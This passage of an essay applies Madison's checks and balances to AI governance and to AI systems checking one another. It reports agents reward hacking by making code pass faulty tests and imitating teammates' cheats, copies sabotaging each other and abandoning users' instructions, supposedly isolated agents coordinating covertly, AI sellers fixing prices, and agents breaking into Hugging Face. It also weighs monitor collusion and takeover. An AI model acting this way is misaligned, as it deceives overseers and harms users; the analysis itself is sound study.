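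Katzke and Futerman give three reasons for setting the value of victory so low. A rival that expects to lose everything might attack first, the winner might lose control of its system, and the system might destroy the winner's democracy. Madison's account of ambition suggests a difficulty with the third reason. The end of checks and balances would be a disaster for the United States, but the president or executive who ended up in charge might welcome it. A model that gives each state a single payoff leaves out the possibility that the people deciding whether to race expect to be among the winners.

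Katzke and Futerman recommend an international agreement that each side can verify, and they expect verification to work because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. That seems doubtful now, because in June 2026 Anthropic was selling one of its most advanced models to the general public. An agreement would probably have to cover commercial companies as well as secret military projects.

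### Many owners or many vetoes

Dividing control of advanced AI can mean two things. Several parties could each own advanced AI and use it as they wish, or they could each have a veto over the same AI. In a simple illustration, each party independently has a 10% chance of favouring some reckless use and a 90% chance of favouring some good one.

| Number of parties | Reckless use happens if any one can act | Reckless use happens if all must agree | Good use happens if all must agree |
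|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.001% | 59% |
| 20 | 88% | practically 0% | 12% |

As critics of distribution fear, adding owners makes a reckless act more likely if the other owners cannot stop it. Advocates of wide ownership hope that the others could. Giving more parties a veto makes a reckless act very unlikely but soon blocks most good uses too. Vetoes also lose most of their value if the parties think alike or answer to the same person, because their decisions are not independent.

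Madison mostly relied on vetoes, requiring both houses and the president to approve a bill rather than letting each act alone. Several proposals for AI would instead give the technology more owners. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in December 2025 for forcing technology to spread. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objects that a few private companies increasingly decide who may work at the frontier and what research they may pursue. Wider access would address his complaint, but it would not give anyone a way to stop a dangerous project, and he accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons.

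A small number of advanced systems with several independent veto-holders would meet more of the objections on both sides. It would limit the spread of dangerous capabilities without leaving one person in charge. But the veto-holders would need something physical to lock, such as the computers or the files that contain the model, and they could not block the use of a stolen copy. The arrangement would also be slow in an emergency.

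### Three attempts at a check in 2026

Events in 2026 gave some indication of how outside checks on AI companies work in practice. Madison offers a useful test for each check, which is whether the party applying it had its own means and motive.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern, and the company had to switch both models off for everyone.

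The department clearly had the means in practice, but its legal authority was less certain. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had advised three times since 2009 that using software remotely was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to let the department control remote access. One of Anthropic's customers went to court to overturn the order, and members of the House of Representatives questioned it in a letter of 18 June, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026).

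The government's motive is harder to judge. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way round Fable's safeguards, but wrote that the technique had exposed only minor flaws that other companies' models could also find. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for concern. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons, and that it was unclear why officials had singled out Anthropic. The Department of War had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February, so some observers suspected the government was targeting it.

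On 26 June the department let selected partners use Mythos 5. In its letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the department mentioned a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", without elaborating. The same day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, and according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), it was unclear what had changed.

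The government showed that it could stop a powerful company within hours, which is more than most proposed checks could do. It also gained influence over who could use the best models of two companies, and the executive branch is one of the parties that might misuse them. Anthropic does not object to such a power in principle, but it wants Congress to set out a transparent process for blocking unsafe models, which would give courts and legislators standards to hold the department to.

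In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. METR had already tried something similar on a smaller scale for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement is a useful defence against misuse of redactions, because its absence from a later report would be a warning.

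METR has a good motive to find problems that companies miss, since its reputation depends on it. But it can only investigate and publish its findings. It cannot stop Anthropic from training or using a model, and it needs the company's consent for access. METR therefore lacks the independence that Madison wanted for each department of government. Its reports could still matter a great deal to somebody with more power, such as a regulator who would otherwise have to take the company's word.

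In July, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state called the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

California comes closest to what Madison had in mind. Its officials answer to their own voters and can sue without the consent of OpenAI or the president. A court can impose penalties and order a company to change its conduct. California may not want to drive away its large AI industry, although that did not prevent this suit. The main weakness is delay, since the suit came about four months after the break-in. A lawsuit can make companies more careful about the next system, but it would be of little use against a system that had already given its owner the power to ignore a court.

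## Whether AI systems can check one another

Madison wanted the departments of government to restrain each other's ambitions. Some writers hope that advanced AI systems could do the same, because another AI system might respond to an attack like the one on Hugging Face in seconds, much faster than a lawsuit could.

### From Madison's angels to many AIs

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann open *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* with the passage from No. 51 that begins "If men were angels, no government would be necessary". They want to avoid a scenario that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described, in which a single AI system suddenly becomes far more capable than everything else and takes over the world. Humanity's future would then depend on whether the system's designers gave it the right goal. To do that, they would need to know what people really want, which philosophers have argued about for thousands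 of years. Peterson and colleagues reply that if people could control what this system does, they could use the same ability to release many such systems at once, serving different owners, so that none could dominate the rest.

This doesn't quite follow, because giving one system a goal and keeping hundreds of systems in balance are different engineering problems, and people might solve one without solving the other. Peterson and colleagues also take comfort from companies and states, which they regard as superintelligences that civilisation has already learned to live with. But companies and states have human staff, who can resign, leak documents or refuse orders.

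They do set one demanding condition, that computers be secure. Software would enforce the rules between AI systems, so a system that could break into the machines running it would be limited only by what Madison called "parchment barriers", written rules that nothing enforces. The break-in at Hugging Face suggests that the world is some way from meeting this condition.

The three writers take the comparison further in their book *Gaming the Future*. In its chapter on AI, published online as Foresight Institute's *WELCOME NEW PLAYERS*, they suggest that Madison saw large institutions as something like superintelligences and feared that their goals would conflict with those of ordinary people. As they read him, he tried to prevent tyranny rather than design an ideal government. They argue that an AI system might accept limits because a small player in a large economy gets much of what it wants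 by dealing with others, and so benefits from rules that make those dealings safe. They admit that this could stop being true if one player grew nearly as large as the rest of the world combined.

### Safety from systems nobody trusts

Both works quote the engineer Eric Drexler's 1986 remark that "AI systems can control AI systems". His *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) gives a more detailed version, which mentions checks and balances but not Madison. He would divide any large task among separate systems so that nobody would have to trust any single one. Some systems would compete to propose plans and others would criticise the plans. People would choose a plan with AI advice, specialised systems would carry it out in stages, and others would report on whether the work kept to its budget and the law.

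AI systems meant to check one another might collude instead. Drexler argues that collusion is easier when there are few systems, when they have similar histories and goals, when they can communicate freely, when they deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others do, and when the collusion can succeed even if a few systems defect. Designers can reverse each of these conditions. If they use many different critics, for instance, a single honest one might expose a deception.

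He thinks developers will do this anyway for practical reasons, since competing proposals and varied critics improve the answers. That is more plausible for the question-answering systems he had in mind than for the agents that companies now build, which often share files and messages throughout a long project. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts that agents which coordinate and specialise will do better than agents that search for software flaws separately. The company's own test was less decisive, because both approaches found flaws at about the same cost within the same parts of the code. But if the prediction is right, keeping agents apart will make them less effective, and developers will need a stronger reason to do it than better answers.

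### The city of sociopaths

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), think that AI systems smart enough to matter would probably collude. In an online supplement to the book, *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, they imagine a city of sociopaths nominally ruled by a few children. The sociopaths start out in warring factions, and the children use a chest of treasure to reward anyone who informs on a plot. This works until the sociopaths can take the chest. The temptation to collude would be greatest when people asked AI systems to help build a superintelligence that served humanity, because success would permanently prevent any system that wanted something else from getting it.

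Yudkowsky and Soares add that if you cannot get one AI to do good work, more AIs are unlikely to help. That is too hasty, because a bank that requires two signatures on a large payment is safer even if its clerks are no more honest than before. The treasure chest argument is harder to answer, because a reward deters plotters only while the people offering it can keep control of it. Humans would therefore need a way to block the AI systems without their cooperation.

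Still, a group that could seize the treasure together may not do so. Most armies could rob their country's treasury but seldom try, partly because no soldier can be sure that the others will join in or share the money. Madison relied on this kind of distrust to slow plots. AI systems might have less of it. The Foresight Institute chapter describes how they could inspect each other's code, prove how the other would behave and so make more credible promises than humans can. The chapter warns of AI agents "out-cooperating humans", a large concession in a book that recommends checks among AIs. Nobody can yet prove much about how a large neural network will behave, so this is a worry about future systems.

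### Copies

An AI system may not have to persuade strangers to join it, because it can copy itself. Goldstein (2024), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, introduced a paper he wrote with Peter Salib. The paper argues that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue, because both humans and AI systems would then gain more from trade than from war. A commenter, pataphor, proposed putting such rights inside a "Madisonian framework" that any AI system would prefer to endless conflict with people.

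Another commenter objected that Madison's system works because each human's abilities are limited. A person who wants great power needs other people, who notice and can unite to prevent it. An AI system could copy itself, coordinate the copies and operate any number of robots. Other AI systems would have to notice every such attempt and stop it in time.

pataphor replied that copying has costs. Copies that stay in perfect agreement are really one system, with more places for an enemy to attack. Copies that have different experiences drift apart, and each then faces a rival that knows how it thinks. Other AI systems would also fear domination. If they joined a plot to destroy humanity, they would afterwards have to live with partners that had just shown how ruthless they were. The objector agreed in the same discussion that several AI systems might stably block each other's bids for power,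 and wanted to see more work on it.

The reply shows that copies could become rivals, but not that they would disagree about human control. Two copies might compete fiercely for customers and still both prefer a world in which humans had no veto. If the copies never diverge, a million of them count as one party, and Madison's remark that acting together gets harder as numbers grow would not apply to them.

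### Three checkers with the same flaw

Copies of an AI system can also fail together without colluding. Suppose three AI checkers examine every use of some dangerous power, any one of them can stop an abuse, and each misses 10% of abuses. If their errors are independent, 0.1% of abuses get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), but if they are copies that make identical errors, 10% do.

If a shared flaw makes all three checkers miss the same 5% of abuses, and each still misses 10% in total, then each misses about 5.3% of the remaining abuses. If those other errors are independent, slightly more than 5% of all abuses get past all three.

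| Checkers | Abuses that every checker misses |
|---|---|
| Three with independent errors | 0.1% |
| Three that share the flaw | 5.01% |
| Ten that share the flaw | 5.00% |
| Two that share the flaw and one with independent errors | 0.5% |

Each checker is as good as before, but the shared flaw makes the group fail fifty times as often. Adding seven more copies hardly reduces the failures, while replacing one copy with an independent checker cuts them by about nine tenths.

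Copies of today's models make very similar choices. When Anthropic had 30 copies build a game at the same time, 18 gave their part of the code the same name.

The table also assumes that one objection is enough. If at least two of the three checkers had to object, even independent checkers would let 2.8% of abuses through. It may be even worse to require an objector to persuade the others, which a checker with a veto doesn't have to do. Anthropic tested groups of four agents, dividing the facts needed for a decision within each group so that the facts all four knew pointed to the wrong answer. Groups running most of its models chose correctly in 17% to 36% of cases, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Groups running its Mythos 5 model chose correctly in about 85%.

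### How cheating spread among agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. They were told not to get around the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made its code pass the faulty test anyway.

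Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat helped only partly. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated.

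Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network cheated by design, and none of the work carried a label. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Where honest agents posted warnings, the share was 12% by that same round. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the agents moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule.

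The agents were imitating one another rather than colluding, since they did not have to agree on anything. But imitation still undermines the separate wills that Madison's checks require. Whether an agent kept the rule depended heavily on what it saw its neighbours do, so a network of 256 agents did not provide 256 independent judgments. Vaid acknowledges that part of the effect may have a more innocent explanation. Honest code always failed, so a teammate's cheat showed agents how to pass as well as suggesting that cheating was tolerated.

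Warnings worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record carried no label, compared with 82% when it marked the cheat as accepted. Official approval given too early can therefore sway agents who would otherwise have objected.

### Whether it crosses between models

Every agent in the 256-agent networks ran on the same OpenAI model, so the networks do not show how cheating would spread through a mixed population. In a separate experiment, Vaid showed an accepted cheat to other models. The other OpenAI models and two small open models also cheated more after seeing it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in 84 attempts and reported the faulty test every time.

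Claude models can also pick up cheating from other models. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small open models to cheat and then gave examples of their work to other models. After ten examples from one of these small models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its submissions and two Gemini models in about 77%. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 17%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in less than 1%. When the examples came from another of the small models, the rate for Claude Opus 4.7 fell to 19%.

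Cheating can therefore spread between models from different companies, but very unevenly, and knowing which company made a model is little help in predicting whether it will resist. A mixed group of checkers should be safer than a group of copies, because the same example of cheating does not lead every model to cheat. People would have to measure how much safer each combination is.

### Copies that fought each other

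Some results are more encouraging for Madison's approach. The reviewer that rejected 171 of 172 cheats ran on the same model as the agents it judged. A likely reason it behaved differently from them is that it had no failing test of its own to pass. Madison wanted an official's motives to come from the office, and here the reviewer's role seems to have affected its behavior more than the model did. Hu and colleagues also found that a separate reviewing agent reduced cheating, though such reviewers sometimes rejected honest work.

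Copies of a model do not automatically side with each other. Anthropic had three copies rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. Because their instructions conflicted, the copies soon began sabotaging each other's work and locking each other out.

With Mythos 5, however, 98% of the runs ended in a truce. Agents that reached a truce often repaired the damage and asked a human to settle the dispute. But in several runs they held a contest to decide which language performed best, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions without consulting them. One agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own side.

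METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated and coordinated with each other. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, notes that there was no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others. He adds that the agents that found each other were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so they may be unrepresentative of agents in general.

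### Whom the checks would protect

AI systems might check one another and still leave humans unprotected. They could honour their contracts with each other and prevent any one system from taking over, while together ruling unchecked over people they did not need. Enslaved people were in a somewhat similar position under the American constitution, whose checks did very little to protect them.

A small experiment by Anthropic shows how rivals can coordinate and leave out a third party, in this case the buyers. Between three and eight AI sellers competed in a simulated market, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no direct way to communicate, they matched prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

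Madison expected rivalry between departments to serve the public because all of them ultimately depended on the people. AI systems would need to depend on humans in a similar way, perhaps for electricity, computers or legal permission to operate. Drexler keeps some of this dependence by leaving the choice of plans to people. Peterson and colleagues expect human labour may eventually have little economic value, and suggest gradually giving people tradeable rights to unclaimed resources in space. These rights would give everyone something to bargain with, provided AI systems still respected them once they were strong enough to ignore them.
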